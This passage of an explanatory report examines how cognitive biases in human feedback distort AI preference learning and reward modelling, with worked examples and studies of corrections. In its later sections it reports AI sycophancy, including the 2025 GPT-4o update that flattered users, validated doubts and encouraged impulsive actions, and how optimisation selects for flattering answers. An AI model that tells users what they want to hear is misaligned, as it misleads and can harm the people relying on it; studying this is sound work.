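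Under weak assumptions, the rankings from this rule never form a cycle, so a system choosing from a finite list will always find at least one option that no other option beats. The rule also never overrules a choice the person makes consistently. However, it often fails to pick a winner, and Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that it is "not universally discerning". They suggest refining it by ignoring choices that people make when something impairs their attention or their ability to process information. If the patient was heavily sedated when she read the mortality figures, her doctor could set that answer aside, and surgery would rank first. If she was equally alert both times, he has no such reason to discard either answer. The refinement therefore depends on recognising which answers are mistakes.

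The remaining test is which treatment would be better for her wellbeing. If deaths fall evenly between the dates in the table, patients live an average of 2.83 of the first five years if they have surgery and 2.87 if they have radiation. These averages are almost equal, but more surgical patients are still alive after five years, so surgery probably gives more years in total. She could still be better off with radiation if she dreads an operation or badly wants to be alive next month. Asking patients afterwards how satisfied they are would help, but people's judgments of their own lives also shift with whatever has their attention.

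Loss aversion raises the same problem. Suppose someone asks $7.12 for a mug she owns but would choose $3.13 over a mug she doesn't own.

| Test | What follows for her prices |
|---|---|
| Consistency | She should have one price, but any single price will do |
| Informed reflection | Her price is whatever she settles on after seeing both answers |
| Choices that hold in every frame | The mug beats any sum below $3.12, any sum above $7.12 beats the mug, and sums in between have no ranking |
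| Wellbeing | The higher price is right only if giving up the mug really costs her that much |

An owner may ask for more because parting with the mug would hurt. If it would, her price reflects a real loss, and an assistant that ignored it would leave her worse off. If she expects it to hurt and it doesn't, she has predicted her feelings wrongly, which is a mistake by her own standards. In 2006 Kermer and colleagues found some evidence of this mistake. People in a gambling task expected losses to affect them more than gains of the same size, but the losses hurt less than they had predicted. However, people's reactions to losing a small sum in a laboratory may be a poor guide to how they would react to losing a home or a job.

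Even a real feeling of loss may be relevant to one decision but not another. Take the person who states a utility of 0.82 for her present health when the figure without loss aversion is 0.70. If gambling on a cure and losing would leave her ill and also tormented by having taken the risk, 0.82 is the right figure for deciding whether she should gamble, but not for deciding how much a certain cure would help her, because a certain cure involves no loss. A developer who corrects all her answers, or none of them, will get one of these decisions wrong.

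### Do people want to follow the rules they break?

Researchers have tested the reflection criterion by asking people what they think of their own inconsistencies. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people Allais's problems, followed by an argument for the answer they hadn't given. When these people chose again, the most common pattern still violated Savage's axiom. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but Humphrey and Kruse have since confirmed the finding by modern experimental standards, according to *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026).

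Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) found more support for the axioms in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They showed 110 people, mostly students, six rules of consistent choice, including transitivity and independence. For each rule, participants could let it make a choice for them or choose for themselves, and their decision could affect their pay. About 85% accepted the rules, while about 10% accepted reversed versions, such as "anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A".

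Participants then chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. Those who had accepted a rule violated it 30% of the time, and those who hadn't did so 24% of the time, which is not a significant difference. Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people each conflict between a rule they had accepted and the choices they had made, and let them change either, both or neither.

| What people did about a conflict | Real rules (468 conflicts) | Reversed rules (124 conflicts) |
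|---|---|---|
| Changed their choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

People therefore treated their choices as the mistake nearly half the time, but the rate varied widely between rules. They changed their choices in 78% of conflicts with a rule called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from A, B and C must also pick A from A and B. They did so in 34% of conflicts with the independence axiom, which expected utility theory depends on.

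*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data without giving extra weight to people with many violations. People were significantly more likely to revise their choices to fit a rule than to fit its opposite for only two rules, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. For independence, people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's online experiment had changed 31% of the conflicting choices to fit the rule and 31% to fit its opposite. Bayle and colleagues then ran a new experiment with 451 people, which confirmed the original findings for irrelevant alternatives, though the effects were smaller. They suggest that people may not recognise violations of more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, leaving a conflict alone is weak evidence that a person rejects the rule.

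Herweg and colleagues suspected that the absurd reversed rules had made the real ones look better, so they dropped the reversed rules and let everyone revise, including people who had rejected a rule at the start. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person followed and endorsed the rule in the end, and as intentional if the person did neither. About 70% of the violations they could clearly interpret were intentional. They could classify only about half of their participants. Of those, 24% never violated a rule, 24% did so by mistake and 52% intentionally violated at least one.

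They had also picked lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, the first lottery offers a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. The second offers the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it looks plainly worse. But a single random number decides both results, and there is a 20% chance that the first lottery pays nothing when the second would have paid €30. Someone who hates regret might sensibly choose the second to avoid that outcome.

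Nielsen and Rehbeck also picked lotteries to provoke violations, so neither the 47% nor the 70% is an estimate of how often inconsistent choices are mistakes in general. In the experiment closest to a framing effect, published in 2021, Benjamin and colleagues asked people to choose between simple lotteries and, separately, between lotteries whose prizes were other lotteries. When people saw both versions of a problem together, they tended to revise their choices to fit the independence axiom. Many people seem to regard the influence of presentation as a mistake once they see it. A developer therefore has reason to show users their conflicting answers, but is not justified in resolving the conflict for them by applying an axiom they may reject.

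### Whether preferences are the right target

In 2024 Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that AI developers shouldn't aim at preferences, even unbiased ones. A ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Some values may not fit on a common scale, and a single utility function would misrepresent anyone who holds such values. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent but doesn't rule out cruel ones. They proposed that an AI system should instead follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate and agree on those standards.

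Li (2026) applies this to hospitals in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. Nurses may focus on holistic care and speaking up for patients, while physicians may focus on diagnosis and treatment. A system trained on their pooled preferences could lose that difference, along with the principles the two professions share, such as respect for a patient's autonomy. Li also describes a proposal by Edelman and colleagues to record "thick" values, which pair each value with its justification.

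A minimal record of the cancer patient's preference would contain only her choice of radiation. A fuller one might include her reason, which is that she wants to live to see her grandchild, due in six months. That reason favours radiation however her doctor words the figures, because more radiation patients survive both the treatment and the first year. So a recorded reason can sometimes settle a conflict that the choices alone cannot. But stated reasons need checking too, as Wu's switched choices showed.

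A standard for the role of medical assistant could avoid the problem altogether, for example by requiring the system to give survival and mortality figures together and leave the decision to the patient. The system could comply without knowing what she prefers. Infante and colleagues suggest that economists similarly respect people's choices without assuming that consistent preferences lie behind them. People who know that context affects their choices may still want others to respect those choices.

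A defender of preferences as the target can reply that standards come from people too, so asking a community which standards it accepts is open to the same biases as asking what it prefers. Negotiation also favours those with the time and organisation to take part. Li acknowledges that participatory methods put the burden on communities to state their values and could worsen existing inequalities. Targeting preferences also protects people from a committee that thinks it knows what is good for them.

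Hausman's position lies between the two. He denies that getting what you prefer is the same as being well off, but accepts well-informed, self-interested and undistorted preferences as evidence of what is good for people. A developer who took this view would keep collecting preferences but look for other evidence when they conflicted. Agreed standards can't replace that evidence in every case. If the cancer patient is unconscious, she can't consider both sets of figures, so somebody still has to judge whether she would want the operation.

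## What an AI system learns from biased answers

When someone gives conflicting answers to two wordings of the same question, the usual way of fitting a reward model hides the conflict. The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the wording, so it treats both answers as noisy reports of a single difference in reward.

### The disease problem as training data

Suppose a developer trains a public-health assistant on answers to the original disease problem. Under the wording about lives saved, 72% of students chose the certain programme, and under the wording about deaths, 22% did. With β set to 1, the difference in reward between the certain programme and the gamble is the logarithm of the odds of choosing the certain one:

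- lives-saved wording only: ln(0.72/0.28) = +0.94
- deaths wording only: ln(0.22/0.78) = −1.27
- half of each: ln(0.47/0.53) = −0.12

Collecting more answers narrows the confidence interval but doesn't remove the effect of the wording. If each respondent gets one of the two wordings at random, the 95% confidence interval around the reward difference of −0.12 runs from about −0.51 to 0.27 with 100 answers, and from about −0.16 to −0.08 with 10,000. The larger sample seems to establish that people slightly prefer the gamble. But if three quarters of the questionnaires had used the lives-saved wording, 59.5% of answers would have favoured the certain programme, and the interval with 10,000 answers would have run from 0.34 to 0.42, even though the respondents' values were the same.

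The obvious repair is to add a bias term for each wording. Let r be the unbiased difference in reward, and let b(saved) and b(deaths) be the amounts by which each wording pushes people towards the certain programme. The two shares then give two equations:

r + b(saved) = 0.94

r + b(deaths) = −1.27

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b(saved) − b(deaths) = 2.21, which is how far apart the two wordings push people. The two equations have three unknowns, so they don't determine r.

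| Assumption about the wordings | r | b(saved) | b(deaths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lives-saved wording is neutral | +0.94 | 0 | −2.21 |
| The deaths wording is neutral | −1.27 | +2.21 | 0 |
| They push equally hard in opposite directions | −0.16 | +1.1 | −1.1 |
| Both push towards the gamble | +2.00 | −1.06 | −3.27 |

Every row predicts shares of exactly 72% and 22%, so a test of fit can't distinguish the rows. A third wording adds a third equation but also a third bias term. The developer could state both the survivors and the deaths, as Druckman did, and assume that this wording is neutral. That assumption would determine r and may well be sensible, but the developer can't confirm it from the answers.

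Statistical software can also hide the choice. A program that favours small bias terms will return −0.16, because that solution keeps the two terms as small as possible. The figure comes from this rule in the program, although it looks like a finding about what people value.

### Values and decision procedures

The same difficulty arises when a system learns from what people do. In an interview by Davey (2018), *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, the researcher Owain Evans imagined someone who has promised to clean the house, gets a last-minute invitation to a party and can't resist going. Her behaviour could show a bias or that she values living for the moment.

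In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved that this ambiguity is completely general. They describe a person by her reward function and her "planner", the procedure that turns her values into actions and includes all of her biases. Together these produce her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation. A system that watches her sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and planner from it. They assume the system already knows the policy perfectly, so further observation can't teach it anything.

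Now take any reward function at all. There is always a planner that turns it into her policy, namely one that ignores the reward function and produces that policy regardless. Her behaviour therefore rules out no reward function. For someone who chooses the certain programme under one wording of the disease problem and the gamble under the other, the explanations include these:

| How she decides | What she values |
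|---|---|
| She always picks what she values most | The certain programme when she reads about lives saved, the gamble when she reads about deaths |
| She always picks what she values least | The reverse |
| She answers by fixed habit | Nothing |
| She tries to pick what she values most, but the wording sways her | The same programme under either wording |

A system that acts on its guess about a person's reward function can serve her very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the system does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

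Scientists often face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The main result of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is that this doesn't work here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair of a planner and a reward function that fits her behaviour already contains a description of that behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The first three explanations in the table add only a line or two of code to a description of the behaviour, so they are among the simplest possible. For example, the fixed-habit explanation is a list of what she does and a reward function that is always zero.

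A sensible explanation of a person's behaviour has a rival of almost the same length, in which she tries to get as little as possible of the opposite of what she values. The two reversals cancel out, so both explanations predict the same behaviour. A system therefore can't use simplicity to decide whether to pursue her values or their opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. A full account of someone's biases would have to specify details such as how far an arbitrary number shifts what she would pay for chocolate, and why the shift is different for wine. It would also have to settle which answers are mistakes, and people disagree about that, as they do over Allais's gambles. The results also depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could give the right explanation a very short name. They hold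 for languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, which most can.

People work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these assumptions normative because they cannot be inferred from any amount of observed behaviour.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision could also help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards will probably win, or she may want to please him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has a better hand. An observer could tell which by looking at her reasoning, but only if they already knew what each step meant. Annotators' written explanations give a similar view of their reasoning, but with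 the weakness that Wu's switched choices exposed.

### Assumptions that narrow the answer

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) proposes assumptions that a developer could use. One is that a person decides in the same way in similar situations. This isn't enough alone, since she could consistently pursue the opposite of her values, so the paper adds a second assumption, either that her decisions are close to optimal or that the developer knows what she wants in some of the situations.

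If the developer knows the correct reward for some questions, it can measure the bias in those answers and subtract it from the answers to the disease problem, provided that the bias is the same in both. Suppose the developer also asks respondents to choose between a certain amount of a company's money and a gamble with the same average, and the company has decided to treat such options as equally good, so the correct value of r is 0. If 68% of respondents choose the certain option under the gain wording, b(gain) is ln(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. If the lives-saved wording biases people by the same amount, the unbiased difference in the disease problem is 0.94 − 0.75 = 0.19, and the assistant should choose the certain programme.

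That conclusion depends on two premises that didn't come from the data. The company stipulated the correct answer about money, and the developer assumed that people are equally biased about money and lives. DeKay and colleagues' results give the developer's assumption some support, since the gap between wordings was similar when they replaced lives with money. But the gap could be similar even if the bias under each wording differed between money and lives.

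A system can also intervene instead of just watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. The observer sees her choices but not the results.

Biechy and colleagues first consider a user with a fixed bias in how she perceives results. If an option works 60% of the time but she mistakes half of its failures for successes, she will perceive a success rate of 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 80%. She will then choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the option worked 80% of the time. They prove that no method based on choices alone can distinguish the two users better than guessing, however many choices it uses.

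Confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes, is different because it grows with confidence. In the model, it can keep a user choosing an inferior option forever. But the observer can test for it by making her favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on the option, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. If she is already confident enough in the option, the observer can tell the two cases apart to any desired accuracy after a finite number of failures.

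This doesn't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Biechy and colleagues assume they know how the user learns and what form her bias takes, and their test depends on those assumptions. The test can also fail for a fixed bias. A user who sometimes overlooks successes but never misses a failure responds to a run of failures just as an unbiased user does. Deliberately making a real user's choices fail also has a drawback, which the researchers' model takes into account.

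The study tested a different bias from framing, availability, loss aversion and authority bias. A fixed shift in answers caused by the wording is closer to the study's fixed bias. Randomising the wording is also an intervention, and it reveals the gap of 2.21, but r remains unknown.

### What a model of the bias can achieve

Researchers were building models of biased people before anyone had proved these limits. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a person's preferences, false beliefs and inconsistency over time from the routes she takes to restaurants. The inconsistency comes from hyperbolic discounting. For example, a reward d days away might count for 1/(1 + d) of its value. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 to her today.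 If both payments come 30 days later, she prefers the $110, because 110/32 is more than 100/31.

In one example, a person ends up at a donut store twice and at a vegetarian café once. The standard model, which allows only for random error, infers that she prefers donuts. The program also allows for the possibility that she was heading for the café and gave in to temptation as she passed the donut store, and it gives a probability of only 0.59 that she prefers the café.

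Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's judgments. When 120 people rated explanations of similar routes, they gave the highest ratings to explanations based on giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the program's inferences somewhat resemble people's, though people could share a mistaken assumption about temptation. The program's treatment of false beliefs is probably more useful for the biases in this report, since availability works largely through beliefs. Such a system could infer that the tenant who would pay £300 a year for a burglar-proof flat overestimates the risk of burglary, rather than that she values avoiding one at £30,000.

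Someone has to specify the bias in such a program, and getting it wrong can do harm. Shah and colleagues describe a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A system that allowed only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night. Shah and colleagues joke that it then deletes the paper so that she can enjoy writing it again.

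The researchers tried to avoid the problem by having a neural network learn the planner from data, using simulated people moving around a grid. Learning the bias gave better estimates of the reward than relying on a wrong assumption about it. But the neural network was a much less accurate planner than an exact calculation, and this worsened the estimates far more than learning the bias improved them, even when the researchers revealed the true rewards for some tasks. They recommended combining data with what psychologists already know about biases. Neural networks have improved a great deal since 2019, so the measured size of that loss is out of date, but extra assumptions are still needed.

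### How irrational behaviour can reveal more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that an AI system can often learn more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one. They simulated people with various kinds of irrationality in 20 small decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. When the system had the correct model of the person, every kind of irrationality except one could, at some strength, reveal more about the reward than rational behaviour did.

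Random error in people's choices can reveal how strongly they prefer one option to another. A perfectly rational commuter who prefers the train to the bus takes the train every time, however slight her preference. If she instead chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, she takes the train more often the more she prefers it, so her choices also show how much the difference matters to her.

Systematic errors can similarly help an AI system learn what people want. In a driving simulation with four possible sets of preferences, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same whatever they wanted, so the system learned almost nothing about their preferences. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead left the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and otherwise merged, so their behaviour revealed about half of the available information about their preferences.

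Loss aversion was the exception, and it was the only one of this report's four biases that Chan and colleagues modelled directly. They gave their simulated people a version of prospect theory's value function, and no degree of loss aversion they tried was more informative than rational behaviour. The benefits of irrationality therefore don't obviously extend to the biases that distort stated goals. Chan and colleagues also say that studies with real people are still needed.

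The other finding is more relevant to current practice. When the system treated a systematic bias as random error, as ordinary reward modelling does, its estimates could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial estimate. An approximate model of the bias was often enough to avoid this. A system given the type of bias but not its strength usually did much better than one that treated the bias as random error.

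### How accurate the model has to be

No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether small mistakes in the model lead to only small mistakes about her values. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that in the worst case they lead to large ones. For any set of observed actions in a problem with continuous actions, such as steering, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward is very far from the one the system infers. The construction is artificial, because it changes her behaviour at precisely the actions that the system happened to observe.

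Under a further condition, they prove a reassuring limit:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model of the person

The model's error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the probabilities it predicts are from the person's real ones. The constant c measures how sharply an action's probability changes with the reward, and a small c makes the limit loose. The condition behind the formula is roughly that once an action has become less attractive as the reward for something increases, further increases don't make it more attractive again. Many natural biases satisfy this condition, but Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

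They also tested the idea with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players. The system's estimates of the goal improved steadily as the researchers shifted its model of the player from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The system only had to infer the position of the landing pad, which is far simpler than anyone's preferences about risk to human life.

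The limit offers little reassurance in the disease problem, because the standard model isn't close to right. It predicts that 47% of people will choose the certain programme under both wordings, far from either real share. Hong and colleagues warn that a developer who relies on their limit where its condition fails could get a disastrous result without knowing it.

### Annotators who misjudge the system

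More recent work has found other ways a standard model of annotators can go wrong. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) studied what annotators believe the system can do. In one of their examples, a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but worse if it might go over the edge. An annotator who prefers the short road may therefore be expressing confidence in the car rather than a taste for risk.

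Their preference model uses the same logistic formula as Bradley–Terry, but scores each action by its expected outcome if the system then behaves as the annotator expects. Suppose the cliff road is worth +1 if the car arrives and −1 if it crashes, while the safe road is worth 0. An annotator who thinks the car will arrive 90% of the time values the cliff road at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and prefers it with probability 0.69. If the trained car will arrive only 30% of the time, the cliff road is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and an annotator who knew this would prefer it with probability 0.40. Training on the first annotator's choices could therefore teach the car to take the cliff road, where it has a 70% chance of crashing.

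Dandekar and colleagues used simple priming to change study participants' beliefs about the system, which significantly changed their preferences. In simulations, annotators who assumed that the system would behave perfectly often produced worse systems than annotators with realistic expectations. Such false beliefs can arise without any of the four biases, but authority bias could contribute if an annotator overestimates a system because it sounds confident or comes from a famous company.

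People may also still be learning which choices serve them best. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies a system that watches someone whose choices start out poor and improve with experience. The paper proves that some methods can recover the person's preferences under certain assumptions about how the person improves, and that in other settings no such guarantee is possible. A learner's errors shrink over time, but a framing effect may persist however long the system waits.

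Other researchers try to limit the influence of a bias without identifying it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), for example, gives less weight to answers that look biased.

### From a biased reward to biased behaviour

Hong and colleagues bounded the error in the reward, not the harm that error causes, because in some environments a tiny difference in the reward leads to very different results.

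The disease problem shows how training can enlarge a bias. If c is now the weight of the penalty for departing from the original model, ideal training multiplies the odds of each choice by exp((difference in reward)/c). Suppose the assistant originally chose the two programmes equally often. The table shows its choices after training on different mixes of the two wordings.

| Questions with the lives-saved wording | People choosing the certain programme | Difference in reward | Assistant choosing it, c = 0.1 | Assistant choosing it, c = 0.02 |
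|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 42% | −0.32 | 4% | Almost never |
| 50% | 47% | −0.12 | 23% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 52% | +0.08 | 69% | 98% |

Moving from an equal mix to a 60–40 mix changes people's answers by five percentage points but, with the weaker penalty, changes the assistant's behaviour by almost 98 points. People's answers are split almost evenly in both cases, at 47% and 52%, and most readers of a survey reporting those figures would describe them that way. As with the power company's grid, the choice of questionnaire largely determines what the system does.

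Optimisation also selects for extreme cases. Suppose annotators' scores depend on an answer's quality and, half as strongly, on how flattering it is, and that the two vary independently across possible answers. If a system picks the higher-scoring of two answers, its choice is on average a quarter of a standard deviation more flattering than a typical answer. If it picks the best of 1,000, its choice is about 1.4 standard deviations more flattering. Quality also rises, from 0.5 standard deviations above average to 2.9, so the search may still be worthwhile. It becomes harmful if a little flattery does no damage but a lot does. Annotators who mostly saw mild flattery would have had little chance to report that damage.

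### The GPT-4o update

A real system appears to have gone wrong in this way in 2025. On 25 April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

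The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and noted that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. The update did well in the company's usual tests, and the small number of users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update.

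The ratings and the trial both depend on what users like, so if users reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do better on both. OpenAI's explanation is the company's judgment of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so the explanation doesn't show how much the thumbs-up signal contributed.

None of the four biases clearly explains the episode. Users didn't have to choose between two descriptions of the same thing, weigh a loss or recall examples. The model deferred to users, which is the reverse of what authority bias would produce. The ratings more likely reflected a liking for praise and agreement, perhaps with some confirmation bias. The case is evidence that optimisation can enlarge a bias in feedback, but it gives little indication of how much optimisation would enlarge framing effects or loss aversion.

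The harm from sycophancy also depends on the task. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared four AI personas that gave people feedback on their writing. Drafts improved by an average of 0.239 points on a 0-to-5 scale with the most sycophantic persona and 0.337 with the objective one. After the researchers adjusted for the task and the quality of the first drafts, they found no significant difference in the final drafts. People had only about three exchanges with the AI per task, so the experiment can't show how months of flattery would affect a writer or someone asking for advice while angry.

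### The assistant that people rated as less helpful

People can also underrate something that helps them. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 people each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, one group used an ordinary chat interface. The other group used an assistant that displayed panels asking them to specify their goals and divide the task into parts before it produced a draft.

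The panels led to briefs that were clearer, better organised and easier to act on. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels, but the group that had used them before still did better and gave the AI clearer instructions. There was also some evidence that this group remembered their topics better three days later. However, they rated the AI as less helpful and found the work more demanding than the other group did.

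A developer who trained the assistant to earn high ratings for helpfulness would probably remove the panels and end up with worse briefs. That is an inference, since Kewenig and colleagues didn't train a system on the ratings. They also didn't preregister the study, and each person rated only one version of the assistant for the first task. Someone who had used both might have realised that the extra effort led to a better brief.

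The low ratings may be reasonable, since the panels take effort and a writer who wants an adequate brief quickly may be right to prefer the ordinary interface. But if she was rating the quality of the help, she seems to have let the difficulty of the work affect her judgment. That is closer to annotators' preference for text that reads smoothly than to any of the four biases. The panels do address one of the four, availability, by prompting people to state goals they might otherwise have left out. A system trained on these ratings could therefore learn to stop asking the questions that remind people of those goals.

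## How well corrections to elicitation work

The panels in the Microsoft experiment changed what people did before the AI system gave them any output. A developer can also correct people's answers afterward, change how the system learns from those answers, help people reflect on what they want, or replace people with AI judges.

### Changing the question

The power company from the section on framing could give every manager both versions of its questionnaire. If the managers resemble the average participant in studies of the disease problem, at least 22% of them will contradict themselves. The company will then know which managers to ask again, but not which of their answers to use. Some managers may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

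Asking people to think about the other side has worked better than asking them to be fair. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. People found the study that agreed with them more convincing, and telling them to be as objective as possible made no difference. The bias disappeared when the researchers asked them whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had reached the opposite result.

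This technique also reduces the pull of arbitrary numbers. In a 2000 study, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked 60 German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low price for it. The price they heard shifted their average valuation by about 1,000 marks. When the researchers also asked for arguments against that price, the shift fell to about 350 marks. The closest test for framing is a 2008 experiment by Almashat and colleagues, in which about 100 students chose between medical treatments. The experiment found the usual framing effect, except among students who had first listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment.

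Asking for many counterarguments can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker reported in 2002 that people who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently became more convinced that the actual outcome had been inevitable. As in the experiment on assertiveness, the difficulty of producing a long list seems to have influenced people more than its contents did. An assistant should therefore ask for only two or three counterarguments, although asking for many forgotten objectives worked well in Bond and colleagues' experiments.

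Decision analysts use consistency checks, which measure the same utility in two ways. The commuter's stated utility of 0.9 for arriving half an hour late may be too high because that outcome was certain and became her reference point. In 1986 McCord and de Neufville proposed avoiding this problem by comparing two gambles. The assistant could offer her a 50% chance of arriving late and otherwise missing the meeting, then ask what chance of arriving on time, and otherwise missing the meeting, would be equally good. She should be indifferent when

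p × 1 = 0.5 × u(late).

If her utility for arriving late is 0.9, she should answer 45%. If she answers 41%, her utility is 0.82, as a loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 2 would imply. The assistant can then show her the conflict and ask her to reconsider. This check is easy to run, but passing it proves little, because people whose prices start from an arbitrary number can also be very consistent.

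### Teaching people to answer as the algorithm expects

Some misunderstandings arise because the algorithm interprets an answer differently from the person who gave it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by changing how people answer. Participants learned the scoring rules of a simple driving game and then compared pairs of short paths.

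Suppose each move loses a point, a coin is worth one point, and reaching a destination ten moves away is worth 50. Path A spends three moves driving away from the destination and collects a coin, while Path B spends three moves driving towards the destination.

| | Points on the path | Best total still possible | Points lost by bad decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −3 + 1 = −2 | −2 + (50 − 13) = 35 | 5 |
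| Path B | −3 | −3 + (50 − 7) = 40 | 0 |

The most common model of preferences in this kind of work, partial return, counts only the points on the path. With β set to 1, it predicts people will choose A 73% of the time. The regret model counts the points lost by bad decisions and predicts people will choose A less than 1% of the time. If people judge by decisions but the algorithm assumes they are counting points, it could learn from their choices of B that coins are bad.

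Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three interventions. They showed people each path's partial return (its points) or regret, trained them to calculate one of these, or changed the question. They replaced the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", with one about which path had better immediate outcomes (for partial return) or which reflected better decision-making (for regret).

| Intervention | Target model | People (target group / control) | Did answers move towards the model? | Did the system learn a better reward? |
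|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training, same game | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No clear change | Yes |
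| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the numbers isn't practical, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward. Rewording takes the least effort but had small effects. In a version of the game with random teleportation, one new question moved people significantly towards a model that the researchers hadn't been aiming for. The researchers judged the last column by eye, from graphs. In their significance tests, they treated each answer as separate evidence, although most groups had only nine or ten people, who gave up to 50 answers each.

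These interventions don't remove biases such as framing effects or loss aversion. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they don't address human irrationality or risk aversion, though they think similar methods might. The same training method moved one group towards partial return and another towards regret, and these can't both be people's undistorted preference. The groups had learned to answer different questions. In the researchers' example, winning a lottery is better than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a bad decision. An algorithm can use either answer if it is designed for the question the person was answering.

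A better question can fix an ambiguity, but a loss-averse annotator who understands "better immediate outcomes" will still give losses extra weight. Unlike most developers, the researchers could also check what the system learned, because they had taught everyone the true scoring rules. No such rules exist when annotators judge medical advice or political arguments, and training might change what they value or teach them to say what the company expects. In either case, the developer would see better agreement with the model.

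### Correcting the answer

Bleichrodt and colleagues' correction for loss aversion and probability weighting leaves the question alone and adjusts the number. If p is the stated utility, the corrected one is

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p)],

where w⁺ and w⁻ are the weights that people give to the chances of gaining and losing. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimates from 1992, a 90% chance of a gain gets a weight of only 0.71, and a 10% chance of a loss gets 0.17. For the commuter's stated utility of 0.90 and a λ of 2.25,

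u = 0.71 / (0.71 + 2.25 × 0.17) = 0.65.

The assistant would have stopped using the fast road when the chance of a closure exceeded 10%, but it will now use that road until the chance reaches 35%.

Bleichrodt and colleagues tested the correction by measuring utilities in two ways: with the standard gamble, in which people adjust a probability, and by asking people to name the certain outcome they consider as good as a fixed gamble. The two methods gave different utilities before the correction but not after it. This supports the correction, although both methods could still give the same wrong utilities.

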